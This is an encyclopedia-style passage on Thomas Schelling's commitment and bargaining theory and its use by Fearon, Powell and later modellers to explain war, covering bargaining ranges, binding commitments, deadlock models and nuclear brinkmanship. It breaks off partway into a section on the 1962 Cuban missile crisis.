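# Schelling's commitment and bargaining theory of conflict, and its use in explaining war

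## Why is war a puzzle if both sides lose by it?

The bargaining theory of conflict, developed in economics and political science, treats wars, strikes, price wars and similar contests as negotiations. The parties want different things, but each stands to lose if they fail to agree. The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the approach in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly through small worked examples. He showed that a party can often gain by binding itself in advance or by threatening harm that both would share. From the 1990s, the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell applied the same reasoning to the narrower question of why states go to war when some peaceful settlement would usually have left both better off.

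For a long time scholars explained a war by finding its motive. Germany fought for status and empire in 1914, and Hitler fought for living space. Once scholars had identified the prize, the war seemed to need no further explanation, since the winner valued the prize more than what it lost by fighting. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, point out that this leaves much unexplained. Wars are rare, and most pairs of states, including some with real conflicts of interest, have not fought each other. The winner's motive also doesn't explain why the loser fights. A state that is sure to lose could hand over the disputed province at once and keep its army and its cities. Two states heading for a stalemate could draw the border where the front line would settle.

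Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the puzzle its standard form. A war ends in some division of whatever the parties fought over. If they had agreed to that division beforehand, each would have had the same share without the deaths and debt. This is true even of a war that a leader wanted and would choose again, because the agreement would have avoided the losses even if the gains outweighed them. The only exception is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

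One familiar answer is anarchy, which in political science means that no authority stands above states to keep order among them. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1959 that war occurs because nothing prevents it. Fearon accepts that anarchy matters, but it explains only why states are able to fight, not why they would prefer war to a less destructive way of settling a dispute. Another answer, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita turned into a formal model in 1981, is that both sides may expect to gain more from war than they lose. This answer compares war only with the status quo. A rational leader would also compare it with every deal the other side might accept, and simple arithmetic suggests that at least one of those deals is nearly always better than war.

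### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Either can choose to fight instead, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth half of $100, less $20, or $30 to each. This expected value after costs is a side's payoff from fighting, and it is the least that side will accept in a settlement. The two payoffs add up to $60, which is $40 less than the sides could share by agreeing, because war would cost them $20 each. Any split that gives the first side more than $30 and less than $70 is better for both than fighting.

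The general version replaces the money with any disputed good of size 1, say a territory, and writes x for the share that goes to side A. Side B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, measured on the same scale as the prize. A's payoff from fighting is then p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. A prefers a settlement to war if x is larger than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is smaller than p + cB. Both prefer the settlement when

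p − cA < x < p + cB.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. With p at 0.5 and both costs at 0.2, it runs from 0.3 to 0.7, as in the example. As long as war has costs, the range is never empty, because it includes x = p. This settlement divides the territory in proportion to each side's chance of winning, so each side gets what war would have given it on average, without the costs of fighting.

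The width of the range is cA + cB and does not depend on p, except that the range is cut short where it would give one side more than all of the territory. Suppose A becomes much stronger and would win four times in five. The range moves to between $60 and $100, so A can expect a better deal, but the two sides still save $40 by not fighting. Lake and Wan conclude from the model that power affects who gets more in a settlement but does not by itself make war more or less likely. Even a side that is certain to lose has something to bargain with. If A were sure to win, fighting would be worth $80 to A, so B could in principle keep almost $20 in a settlement that A would still prefer to war.

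Fearon defines the costs of war, cA and cB, relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense even if a war between them would do little damage. As costs fall, the range of acceptable splits narrows. If war cost each side only $2, the range would run from $48 to $52. A settlement would still exist, but Fearon suspects that any other obstacles to agreement are harder to overcome when the range is that small.

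### What the result assumes

The argument depends on both sides recognising that there is some true probability of victory. If each side instead felt certain of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no division of $100 could give both that much. Fearon replies that the two estimates cannot both be right and that rational leaders should know this. They should conclude that a mutually acceptable deal exists, even if they cannot identify it. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he adds that two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement must come from information that only one of them has. This is a demanding standard of rationality. Fearon finds it entirely plausible that military analysts with the same facts would interpret a complicated situation differently, but he counts that as a failure of full rationality and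 sets it aside.

Each side's attitude to risk also matters. The $100 example treats a certain $50 as equal in value to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Most leaders presumably dislike such a bet when they could lose a war, and their dislike makes peace easier. For instance, if the value of a share grows with its square root, and the war still costs a fifth of the value of total victory, a side would accept as little as $9 to avoid fighting, and the range of splits that both sides prefer to war runs from $9 to $91. A taste for risk makes peace harder. If value grows with the square of the share, each side demands about $55, so no split of the $100 satisfies both. Fearon compares a leader with such a taste to a compulsive gambler who repeatedly stakes the state and the regime. He doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

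Finally, the sides must be able to divide what they are fighting over. Even when a prize looks indivisible, states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. The quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which only one of them could hold. But the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

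Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that neither indivisible prizes nor a taste for gambling removes the bargaining range. The two sides could have the same chances of winning without the losses of fighting by tossing a coin weighted to match their odds on the battlefield. In the example, the toss is worth $50 to each side and the war $30. The difficulty is getting the loser of the toss to honour it. Powell's argument seems logically sound, and it shifts the problem from the nature of the prize to whether the agreement can be trusted.

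*Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), lists the model's other usual simplifications: each state acts as one person, nobody misperceives anything, keeping an army costs nothing, and a war is settled by a single random draw that ends the game. Researchers have since relaxed all of these. Treating the state as one person perhaps matters most for the puzzle, because leaders who gain from victory while soldiers and citizens bear the costs may not find war costly at all. Fearon thinks this is very important in practice but leaves it out to see what other explanations remain.

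An explanation of war has to show why the parties failed to find a settlement inside the range, or could not rely on one another to keep it. Fearon finds two explanations that meet this test. One is private information, which the side that holds it has reason to misrepresent. The other is a commitment problem, in which a side cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that both prefer to war. He concedes that secrets and the lack of a world government are always present, so neither alone explains why one crisis ends in war and another does not. To explain that, the theory needs factors that vary, such as how fast power is shifting between the two sides or how much each would lose by fighting.

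### Threats and expectations

The bargaining range limits the possible outcomes but doesn't determine which one the two sides reach. In the example, they still have $40 to divide, and each extra dollar for one side is a dollar less for the other. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) is built around the idea that nearly all conflicts combine opposed interests with a common interest in avoiding the worst outcomes. Only a war of extermination comes close to pure opposition. "Winning" therefore means doing well by one's own values, and a party may do that by making a concession.

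Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A payoff is the value of an outcome to a player. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines this as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can expect to do better by changing only their own.

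An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In one of Myerson's examples, two players each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99 or leave it to the other. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In one equilibrium the first player claims and the second defers, and in another they swap roles. In a third, each claims with probability 0.99, so they fight about 98 percent of the time and each has an expected payoff of zero. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium occurs, because it also depends on what the players expect of each other. A player who could convince the other that she will claim regardless would get the asset.

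It is hard to convince the other side that a threat or promise is real. A threat or promise is credible when the other side has reason to believe that its maker will carry it out, and a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would badly hurt the threatener. Belief also depends on private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. A poker player's hand and a general's plan of attack are both private information. Resolve is how much loss or risk a side will accept over the issue in dispute.

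In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to prevent an act, from compellence, which uses a threat to bring one about. The word "compellence" seems to have originated in that book, according to the weblog Arms Control Wonk (2017). In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a rival's path can sit there while the rival decides whether to crash. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder task, because he must approach so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the collision. A compellent threat also often requires its maker to begin the punishment and continue it until the other side gives in, so it must be a punishment that the threatener can bear too.

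Both kinds of threat are ways of bargaining. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling contrasts taking something by brute force with making someone hand it over. Making someone hand it over works only if the victim expects to escape the harm by complying, so it requires some common interest. The power to hurt also affects the bargaining range, whose upper end, p + cB, rises with B's costs. If A can make a war more painful for B, A can demand more without fighting, even though A is no more likely to win.

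### From foreign aid to the causes of war

Schelling developed his theory of bargaining before he applied it to war. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir from 1993, he recalled that his main idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book on game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in Europe and Washington, working on the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe, and in military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. He set it out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The historian Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces the essay to those negotiations among allies and warns against reading nuclear strategy into it. Schelling drew the parallel with military conflict only after a summer in 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute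 that worked on national strategy.

The 1960 book brought the parallel to a wide audience. Its basic premise, that conflict and common interest can belong to the same structure, was less obvious then than it looks now. In a later preface, Schelling recalls that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, visited him and said he had never grasped this before reading the book. Myerson credits the book's questions about binding promises and threats with prompting the game theorists Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten to develop the theory of games in which players cannot assume that agreements will hold.

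Applying bargaining theory to the causes of war took longer, and several people contributed. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey compared diplomats to merchants, who have prices at which they will buy or sell concessions and are sometimes too far apart to make a deal. He held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, though he attributed the disagreement largely to national moods and self-deception. In *How a War Ends* (1979), Wittman argued that fighting continues unless both sides believe a settlement would make them better off. By 1985 the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator had stated the puzzle explicitly, observing that both parties would usually do better if the expected loser paid off the expected winner instead of fighting.

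Fearon claimed little novelty in 1995 for the ideas he used. His contribution was to sort them and to show that several well-known explanations of war did not explain why the parties failed to settle. In 2006 Powell simplified the scheme by treating indivisible prizes as a commitment problem. He also objected that most formal work until then had relied too heavily on private information, which explains long wars poorly because enemies usually know each other rather well after a few years of fighting. Lake and Wan now call the bargaining view the ruling paradigm in the study of war, and cite its place in widely used textbooks. Lake was an early convert and co-wrote one of those textbooks, so this is partly a participant's judgement. Lake and Wan say the main remaining criticism concerns the rationality of leaders.

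### Two meanings of commitment

This work uses the word "commitment" in two senses that are easy to confuse. For Schelling, a commitment is an act by which a party binds itself to a course it might later prefer to abandon, and it is a source of strength in bargaining. His example is a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him and hopes to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher is useless if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all. The seller can see that he will refuse it, and if she would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, she accepts his price. The buyer gets the price he wanted by making every higher price in the bargaining range unattractive to himself. But if the seller has made a similar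 bet against going below $19,000, there is no sale.

Fearon and Powell consider people who would like to bind themselves but cannot. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather agree to leave each other alone than face a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise to keep that agreement, because each knows that the other would take a safe shot if he could. This inability to make a binding promise is a commitment problem, and here it leads to violence.

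A court can enforce the house buyer's bet, but the gunslingers have no sheriff to enforce an agreement between them. Schelling noted in 1960 that nations, like outlaws, cannot appeal to a higher authority to enforce a contract. A government that wants to bind itself therefore needs a substitute for a court.

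## How can a bargainer gain by binding itself?

The house buyer and the seller would both prefer any price between $16,000 and $20,000 to no sale. At each of those prices, at least one of them could concede more, and both know it. A side concedes when it thinks the other won't, but the other is also guessing whether that side will concede. Schelling looked to their tactics, especially those that limit a bargainer's own choices, to explain which price they reach.

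In Schelling's theory, strength and skill are not always advantages in bargaining. If a man at the door threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because he looks more likely to do it. Donors may support a government too weak to collect its taxes but refuse one that could fund itself.

### The house and the bet

A true statement is usually easier to prove than a false one, so Schelling advises a buyer who wants to be believed to make his claim true. The buyer's bet, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, does this. A buyer who wants the house because it is near his business could instead move the business, so that the house really would be worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. The bet works better because the house keeps its full value to him and he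 owes nothing if the seller accepts his price.

The seller then does best to accept, unless she is angry enough to withhold the house out of spite. A forfeit of $4,000 would be just large enough to bind the buyer. If the forfeit were only $1,000, the buyer would still rather pay $18,000 than lose the house, so the seller could hold out for that price.

The seller also has a way to undo the bet. The third person collects the $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, so the seller can offer that person, say, $100 to cancel the bet, and add that otherwise she will sell at $16,000 and he will get nothing. He should accept, and the buyer is then free to pay more. Because the forfeit only moves money from one person to another, the original range of prices returns if everyone involved can negotiate together. The bet therefore protects the buyer only if the third person is hard to reach or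 unwilling to deal. The buyer might bet with many people at once, so that the seller would have to track them all down. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

### Ways of binding oneself

Few bargainers can place such a bet, but many can arrange something similar. A buyer can send an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and will not meet again for months. American negotiators have a firm position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and clearly won't reconvene in time to change them. An agent may also have motives that the principal lacks. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

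A bargainer often has nothing to pledge but its reputation. Schelling describes union leaders who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would accept much less. Management then knows that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for $1.60. Governments similarly use public statements to stir up opinion against any concession, so that a leader who gives way suffers politically at home (later writers call this loss audience costs). The method works only if the audience knows both the opening demand and the final terms. A side with no audience of its own will therefore prefer secret talks, and two sides that both fear deadlock may agree to keep their talks secret.

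Other negotiations can serve the same purpose. A union that deals with many employers can say that a concession to one would seriously weaken its position with the rest, an argument unavailable to an employer that deals only with that union. These other negotiations can include later ones with the same opponent. A government may resist a minor encroachment even if it loses more by resisting than the territory is worth, because it expects the neighbour to judge its later threats by how it responds.

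A commitment is also easier to believe when it rests on a principle. Few people would believe that $2.07½ is a union's final figure when $2.02¼ would be nearly as good. But if the union demands a share of profits or a rise in line with the cost of living, the calculation may produce the same odd figure, and a concession would then discredit the principle as well as lower the wage. A negotiator who wants a concession therefore sometimes has to give the other side an excuse for it. For example, if the employer can show that "productivity" has several meanings, the union may be able to accept less and still say that it kept its word.

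A commitment must be hard to reverse, or the rival will wait for the bargainer to abandon it. The rival must also see and understand it, or the bargainer gives up flexibility for nothing. The bargainer must also commit first. Schelling imagines a society in which anyone can make an offer final by adding "cross my heart". If each side knows what the other would accept, the first to speak wins, because the other can only take the offer or leave it. The demand must still leave the rival better off than no deal, and a bargainer who misjudges this is stuck with a position that the rival cannot accept.

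Real commitments are seldom this clear. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to make them. Most methods are ambiguous or only sometimes available, and not equally available to both sides. A democratic government, for example, may find it easier or harder than a dictatorship to tie itself to public opinion. Who can commit, and how firmly, depends largely on institutions and can't be determined from theory alone.

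### Threats and promises

Some threats only describe what a party would do anyway, as may be true when a country says it will fight if invaded. A threat requires a commitment when carrying it out would hurt the threatener too, as when a union says it will hold a long strike over a few cents. The union doesn't want to strike, either before or after the employer refuses. It can still gain by binding itself to strike, because if the threat works, it won't have to.

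Schelling gives an example with two projects. Each costs 3 to whoever carries it out, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. A and B cannot pay each other. A will do neither project, since each would cost him more than it is worth to him. B will do both by herself and gain 2 in total. But suppose she binds herself to do one project if A does the other, and to do nothing if he refuses. A now gains 1 if he agrees and nothing if he refuses, so he agrees, and B's gain rises from 2 to 5. If B had not bound herself, A could have ignored her threat to do nothing, because carrying it out would mean giving up the gain of 2 she could get by doing both projects.

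Schelling compares this with the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, under which judges ask who could still have prevented an accident after the other party no longer could. A bargainer who commits leaves the rival with that last chance. The threatened act need not hurt the rival more than the threatener, and the harm can be very large, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. The harm is too large only if the rival does not believe the threat. This seriously limits states that threaten nuclear war, and they may have to threaten a risk of war instead.

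The threatened party can use commitments too. A police officer who writes the car's license number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver cannot give in to the driver's threats, because he cannot erase it. Some trucks carry a sign stating that the driver has no control over the lock and alarm. These measures work only if they come before the threat. Being out of town when the threat is delivered does not help if the other side has already bound itself to carry it out.

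If a threat fails, both sides would usually prefer to forget it. The threatened party can foresee this and will look for loopholes. If the threat is vague about which acts would trigger it, both sides will find it convenient to decide that none has occurred. Schelling therefore recommends tying threats to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones. A government might punish carrying weapons, for example, because that is easier to observe than an intention to use them.

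A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can release the promiser from it. Schelling points out that the law gives corporations a right to be sued, which helps them borrow, because nobody would lend to a company that they couldn't take to court. Without a court, a useful promise may be impossible. A kidnapper may want to free his prisoner, and the prisoner may sincerely offer to keep silent, but the prisoner has no way to bind himself. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then reveal it if the prisoner talked. Similarly, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it unusable for military purposes, because neither can trust the other's word.

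Another solution is to split a large commitment into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks that the other won't. If they pay in a hundred instalments, each risks only $10,000 at a time and can stop as soon as the other does. Each still has a reason to cheat on the last instalment, and two perfectly calculating people who foresaw this might never begin. The method seems to work only if each has some hope that the other values the rest of the arrangement. The early payments help to create that hope.

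Threats are also more believable when they are divided into small steps. A country may not believe a donor that threatens to end all aid, since the break would hurt both. If the donor instead threatens to cut a little aid for each misuse of funds, it can carry out the first few threats with little harm to itself, which makes the rest more believable. But an opponent can also divide its actions, and if the only punishment available is a huge one, it can advance in steps too small to justify it.

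### When both sides bind themselves

The tactic is most dangerous when both sides use it at once. Schelling imagines people in his "cross my heart" society bargaining by post. An offer becomes binding when its writer signs it, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer signs for $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is on its way, they have made a sale impossible, although many prices would have suited both. Someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment can't stop him from making his own. Each has to consider before signing that the other may already have signed, and this fear may discourage both from signing.

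In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford turned this idea into a formal model. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes its two stages. The sides first announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each side learns privately how much it would lose by backing down, and decides whether to do so. If neither backs down, there is no deal. Crawford found that when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, disagreement must be possible in every equilibrium (Dutta, 2011, *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*). This is surprising because one would expect weak commitments to be less dangerous than strong ones.

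A simplified example shows why they can be worse. Two sides have 100 to divide, and before they meet each can try to commit to taking 70. An attempt succeeds with probability q. If neither side ends up committed, they split the 100 evenly. If only one does, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both do, they get nothing. When q is 0.3, a side's expected payoff depends on the two choices as follows.

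| | Other side tries | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Try to commit** | 45.5 | 56 |
| **Hold back** | 44 | 50 |

If only one side tries to bind itself, it gets 70 three times in ten and 50 otherwise, or 56 on average. If both try, there is a probability of q², or 9 percent, that both attempts hold and the sides deadlock, leaving each with nothing. Otherwise they share the full 100, so each can expect 50(1 − q²), or 45.5. Trying is better than holding back whatever the other side does, so both try, and each expects 45.5 when it could have had 50. Deadlock can therefore occur even though neither side has made a mistake.

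More reliable commitments can make a side more cautious. If the other side tries to commit, holding back is worth 50 − 20q and trying as well is worth 50(1 − q²), so holding back is better once q is above 0.4. At q = 0.5, holding back yields 40 and trying yields 37.5. One side may then commit while the other gives way, but the payoffs don't determine which side commits, and deadlock is still possible if each is unsure what the other will do. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each tries with probability 0.4/q. For any q above 0.4, they reach deadlock 16 percent of the time and each expects 42.

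The figure of 70 is arbitrary, and a side that could choose its demand would ask for more, because a flexible opponent prefers any share to nothing. Suppose each side tries to claim almost everything. A side that holds back against such a rival expects about 50(1 − q), since it gets something only when the rival's attempt fails. A side that tries still expects 50(1 − q²), which is higher for every q between 0 and 1. If attempts hold nine times in ten (q = 0.9), a side expects 9.5 from trying and 5 from holding back, so both try, and they deadlock 81 percent of the time.

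Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where committing has a small cost. They repeatedly eliminate any strategy that does worse than another whatever the rival does. When attempts can fail, only one outcome survives, with deadlock occurring with probability q². When attempts never fail, three outcomes survive: one side takes everything, the other side does, or there is a high probability of conflict. The cost makes an even split unstable. If one side is sure that the other has committed to 50, it can get 50 without the cost of committing itself. But the other side would then do better to demand more, because its rival is not committed.

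In an earlier paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that when commitments are irrevocable, the only alternative to costly conflict is for one party to have authority over the other. This goes much further than Schelling, who thought the risk of deadlock might itself deter people from committing. In these models, that risk is often not enough to deter them. Rational parties can therefore fail to agree even though neither has private information about the prize or the other's preferences, which doesn't fit easily under either of Fearon's two headings. But this result depends on deadlock being final, and two sides that had blundered into incompatible positions would normally want to talk again.

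### Weak, costly and short-lived commitments

Later models make different assumptions about how a commitment ends and reach different results. In his 2012 thesis, Dutta assumes that both sides know in advance the penalty for backing down, which rises with the size of the concession. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each unit conceded and the sides are again dividing 100. If A demands 80, B could accept the remaining 20, but she does better to demand 45. The demands then exceed the total by 25, so either side would face a penalty of 25 for conceding. A's demand is too high for B to gain by backing down, since she would be left with 20 − 25 = −5 and prefers deadlock. A would be left with 55 − 25 = 30 and prefers to concede.

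This limits how much either side can demand, and in the equilibria that Dutta studies they always agree. When each side's cost of conceding is 1, each gets between a third and two thirds. If A's cost doubles, A's share rises to between a half and three quarters, which is consistent with Schelling's claim that a bargainer can gain by raising its own cost of backing down. As both costs become very large, the possible divisions narrow to one, in which the shares are proportional to the costs.

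*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends this to many rounds, with the parties making new demands after each failure. If the parties would abandon any plan that they would both rather renegotiate, they agree at once. Otherwise, there are also equilibria in which they delay agreement, starting with extreme demands and gradually softening them.

The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study commitments that stay in force until they lapse at random. The sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment lapses, and the terms are more equal when commitments lapse quickly. In contrast, Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, assume that commitments last for a single round and reduce a side's payoff slightly more the larger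 the share it claims. The sides take turns making offers. They agree immediately, and the side that receives the first offer has the advantage. The proposer has no reason to commit, since she can adjust her offer to whatever the responder has demanded. The responder knows this and demands the most that the proposer would give rather than wait for the next round. If a deal one round later is worth nine tenths as much, the responder gets about 53 of 100, which is what the proposer would get without commitments.

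Even commitments that almost never hold can affect the terms of a deal. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance that his government would give way to its creditors on pensions and labour. In July he signed a preliminary deal that broke nearly all of his "red lines". Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* examines why a leader would draw lines that most observers expect him to cross. In the model, if both sides turn out to be free to compromise, they settle somewhere between their opening positions, so a tough opening position improves a side's final terms. The small chance that this position is binding also makes the rival afraid to insist on its own opening position. If the sides are risk-neutral and alike except that one side's attempts to commit are three times as likely to hold, that side gets three quarters of the gains.

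Tatur's explanation of the compromise is persuasive, but the model often predicts too small a gap between the opening demands. If commitments hold one time in a hundred, the two demands should add up to only about 1 percent more than what is at stake. But in one of Tatur's examples, a German metalworkers' union asked for a 5.5 percent pay rise in 2015, the employers offered 2.2 percent, and they settled on 3.4 percent.

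With more than two parties, the voting rule affects whether commitment causes delay. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) model a group in which each member declares the smallest share it will accept, with some chance that the declaration binds. If every member has a veto, there is always an equilibrium in which all of them make extreme demands and cause delay, and when declarations seldom bind, every equilibrium involves delay. Under any rule short of unanimity, the delay disappears, because the proposer leaves out whoever demands the most and members compete to be included. Miettinen and Vanberg mention Turkey's public stand on the applications of Finland and Sweden to join NATO, where every member had a veto.

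In the laboratory, people have been less aggressive than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide €12. One proposed a division and the other could reject it, in which case the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. When only responders could commit beforehand to a minimum, they asked for about half, although self-interest would have led them to demand €10. When both could commit, both still stayed close to an even split, although proposers had nothing to gain by committing. In the later rounds nearly all pairs agreed, whereas without commitments responders still rejected many low offers.

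Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this behaviour. Their participants had an obvious fair division to aim for, and every commitment was certain to hold. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case that worried Crawford, in which each side demands too much because it hopes the other's commitment will fail.

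## How can a state threaten a war it would not choose to start?

A union can gain by threatening a strike it doesn't want, but only if the employer believes the threat. Nuclear threats are much harder to make believable. In the 1950s and early 1960s, strategists expected both the United States and the Soviet Union to acquire second-strike forces, meaning nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and devastate the attacker in return. Each government could then inflict damage far greater than anything the other could gain from war. But a government that launched a full nuclear attack would also bring about its own country's destruction, and its opponent would know this. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, adds that if both sides can do the same damage, one might expect their threats to cancel out, leaving neither able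 to use its weapons to get its way.

The American strategist Daniel Ellsberg described the general problem in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). In his game, the victim of a threat can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept resistance or punish it. Ellsberg lists four ways to make the threat believable when punishing would also hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational (or be irrational, like Hitler). The house buyer used a forfeit, but this is of little use to a government that threatens nuclear war, because a forfeit works only if losing it would be worse than carrying out the threat.

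### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposed that a state could threaten a risk of nuclear war. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state would send ships or troops somewhere, or put its forces on alert, creating some chance of a war that neither side wanted. A government that would never choose a nuclear war might still accept a small chance of one if the dispute mattered enough.

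Schelling compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to push the other over, since both would fall. But the edge is a curved slope with loose gravel, where a climber might slip without meaning to. By stepping further down the slope, one climber can put both in danger, and the other may give in to make him stop. This would not work if the ground were firm and the edge sharp, because they could then stand an inch from the drop without frightening each other. Deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first is called brinkmanship.

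In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling made the same point with an altered game of chess. He added an outcome called disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. Suppose disaster follows automatically whenever one player's queen and the other's knight are both across the centre line. The first player to cross then keeps the other out, like a driver who parks across a rival's path. Suppose instead that the referee rolls a die after each move while both pieces are across, and disaster follows only on a one. The second player may now cross too, because the immediate risk is only one in six. Each player can hope the other will retreat before the next roll.

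The cumulative chance of disaster is 17 percent after one roll, 31 percent after two, 42 percent after three and 52 percent after four. But a player who has survived three rolls faces only a one-in-six risk on the fourth. If she thinks at every stage that the other player is about to retreat, she may stay in for all four rolls, even though she would not have accepted a 52 percent risk at the start.

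### How much risk a side will run

Ellsberg's term for the most risk that a side would accept before giving in is its critical risk. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 10 to a side, yielding is worth −10 and disaster is worth −100. Let r be the probability that standing firm ends in disaster, and suppose that otherwise the other side gives way. Standing firm is then worth

10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r.

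This is better than −10 as long as r is below 20/110, or about 18 percent. If yielding would cost the side 30, it would stand firm up to 40/110, or about 36 percent. Disaster is equally bad in both cases, but the side with more to lose by yielding will run twice the risk. This is why the two arsenals don't simply cancel out. Powell defines resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that a state would run to prevail. It rises with the value of winning and the cost of yielding, and falls as disaster becomes worse.

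Anything that makes disaster less terrible therefore makes a state bolder. If missile defences reduced the loss from disaster from 100 to 60 for the side that would lose 10 by yielding, its critical risk would rise from 18 to 29 percent. Powell concluded in 2003 that an American missile defence would make a hostile state with a few nuclear weapons somewhat more likely to back down. But unless the defence was extremely effective, it would probably also raise the chance of a nuclear weapon striking the United States. Even if American leaders didn't overrate the defence, they would press harder in a crisis because they had less to lose, and more crises would reach a dangerous stage.

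Powell argues that there would be no crisis if both sides knew whose critical risk was higher, even if they didn't know the exact figures. The less resolved side would know that its opponent could always go further, so it would do better to yield at once than to run some risk and yield later. A crisis of this kind therefore occurs only when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side thinks that the other may give way.

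Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, gave critical risk a firmer basis in game theory by modelling a crisis as a series of moves between states that lack full information. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, made each side uncertain of the other's resolve and found that the more resolved state may lose, because each state acts on what it believes about the other. A state may even become less likely to prevail as its own resolve increases, so the usual description of a crisis as a contest of resolve can mislead. Powell also found that severe conflicts of interest produce fewer crises than milder ones, presumably because a challenger has more reason to expect resistance.

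Powell also found that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. This is consistent with the claim that crises require uncertainty, because reducing uncertainty does not eliminate it. Suppose that a state values the status quo at 0 and has the payoffs above: 10 for winning, −10 for yielding and −100 for disaster. If it challenges a rival who stands firm, it will endure one roll of Schelling's die and then back down, which is worth −25 on average. It should challenge only if it thinks the rival is at least 71 percent likely to give way immediately. If the true figure is 80 percent but the state believes it is 60, it will not challenge. If it knew the true figure, it would start a crisis, with a one-in-five chance of meeting a rival who stands firm.

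### Cuba, 1962

Schelling used the Cuban missile crisis to illustrate his theory. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval "quarantine" to stop ships from carrying more weapons to the island, and prepared for an air strike and an invasion. The quarantine could not remove the missiles already there, but it brought American and Soviet ships close together, where a captain on either side might open fire. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to decide whether to let this risk continue.

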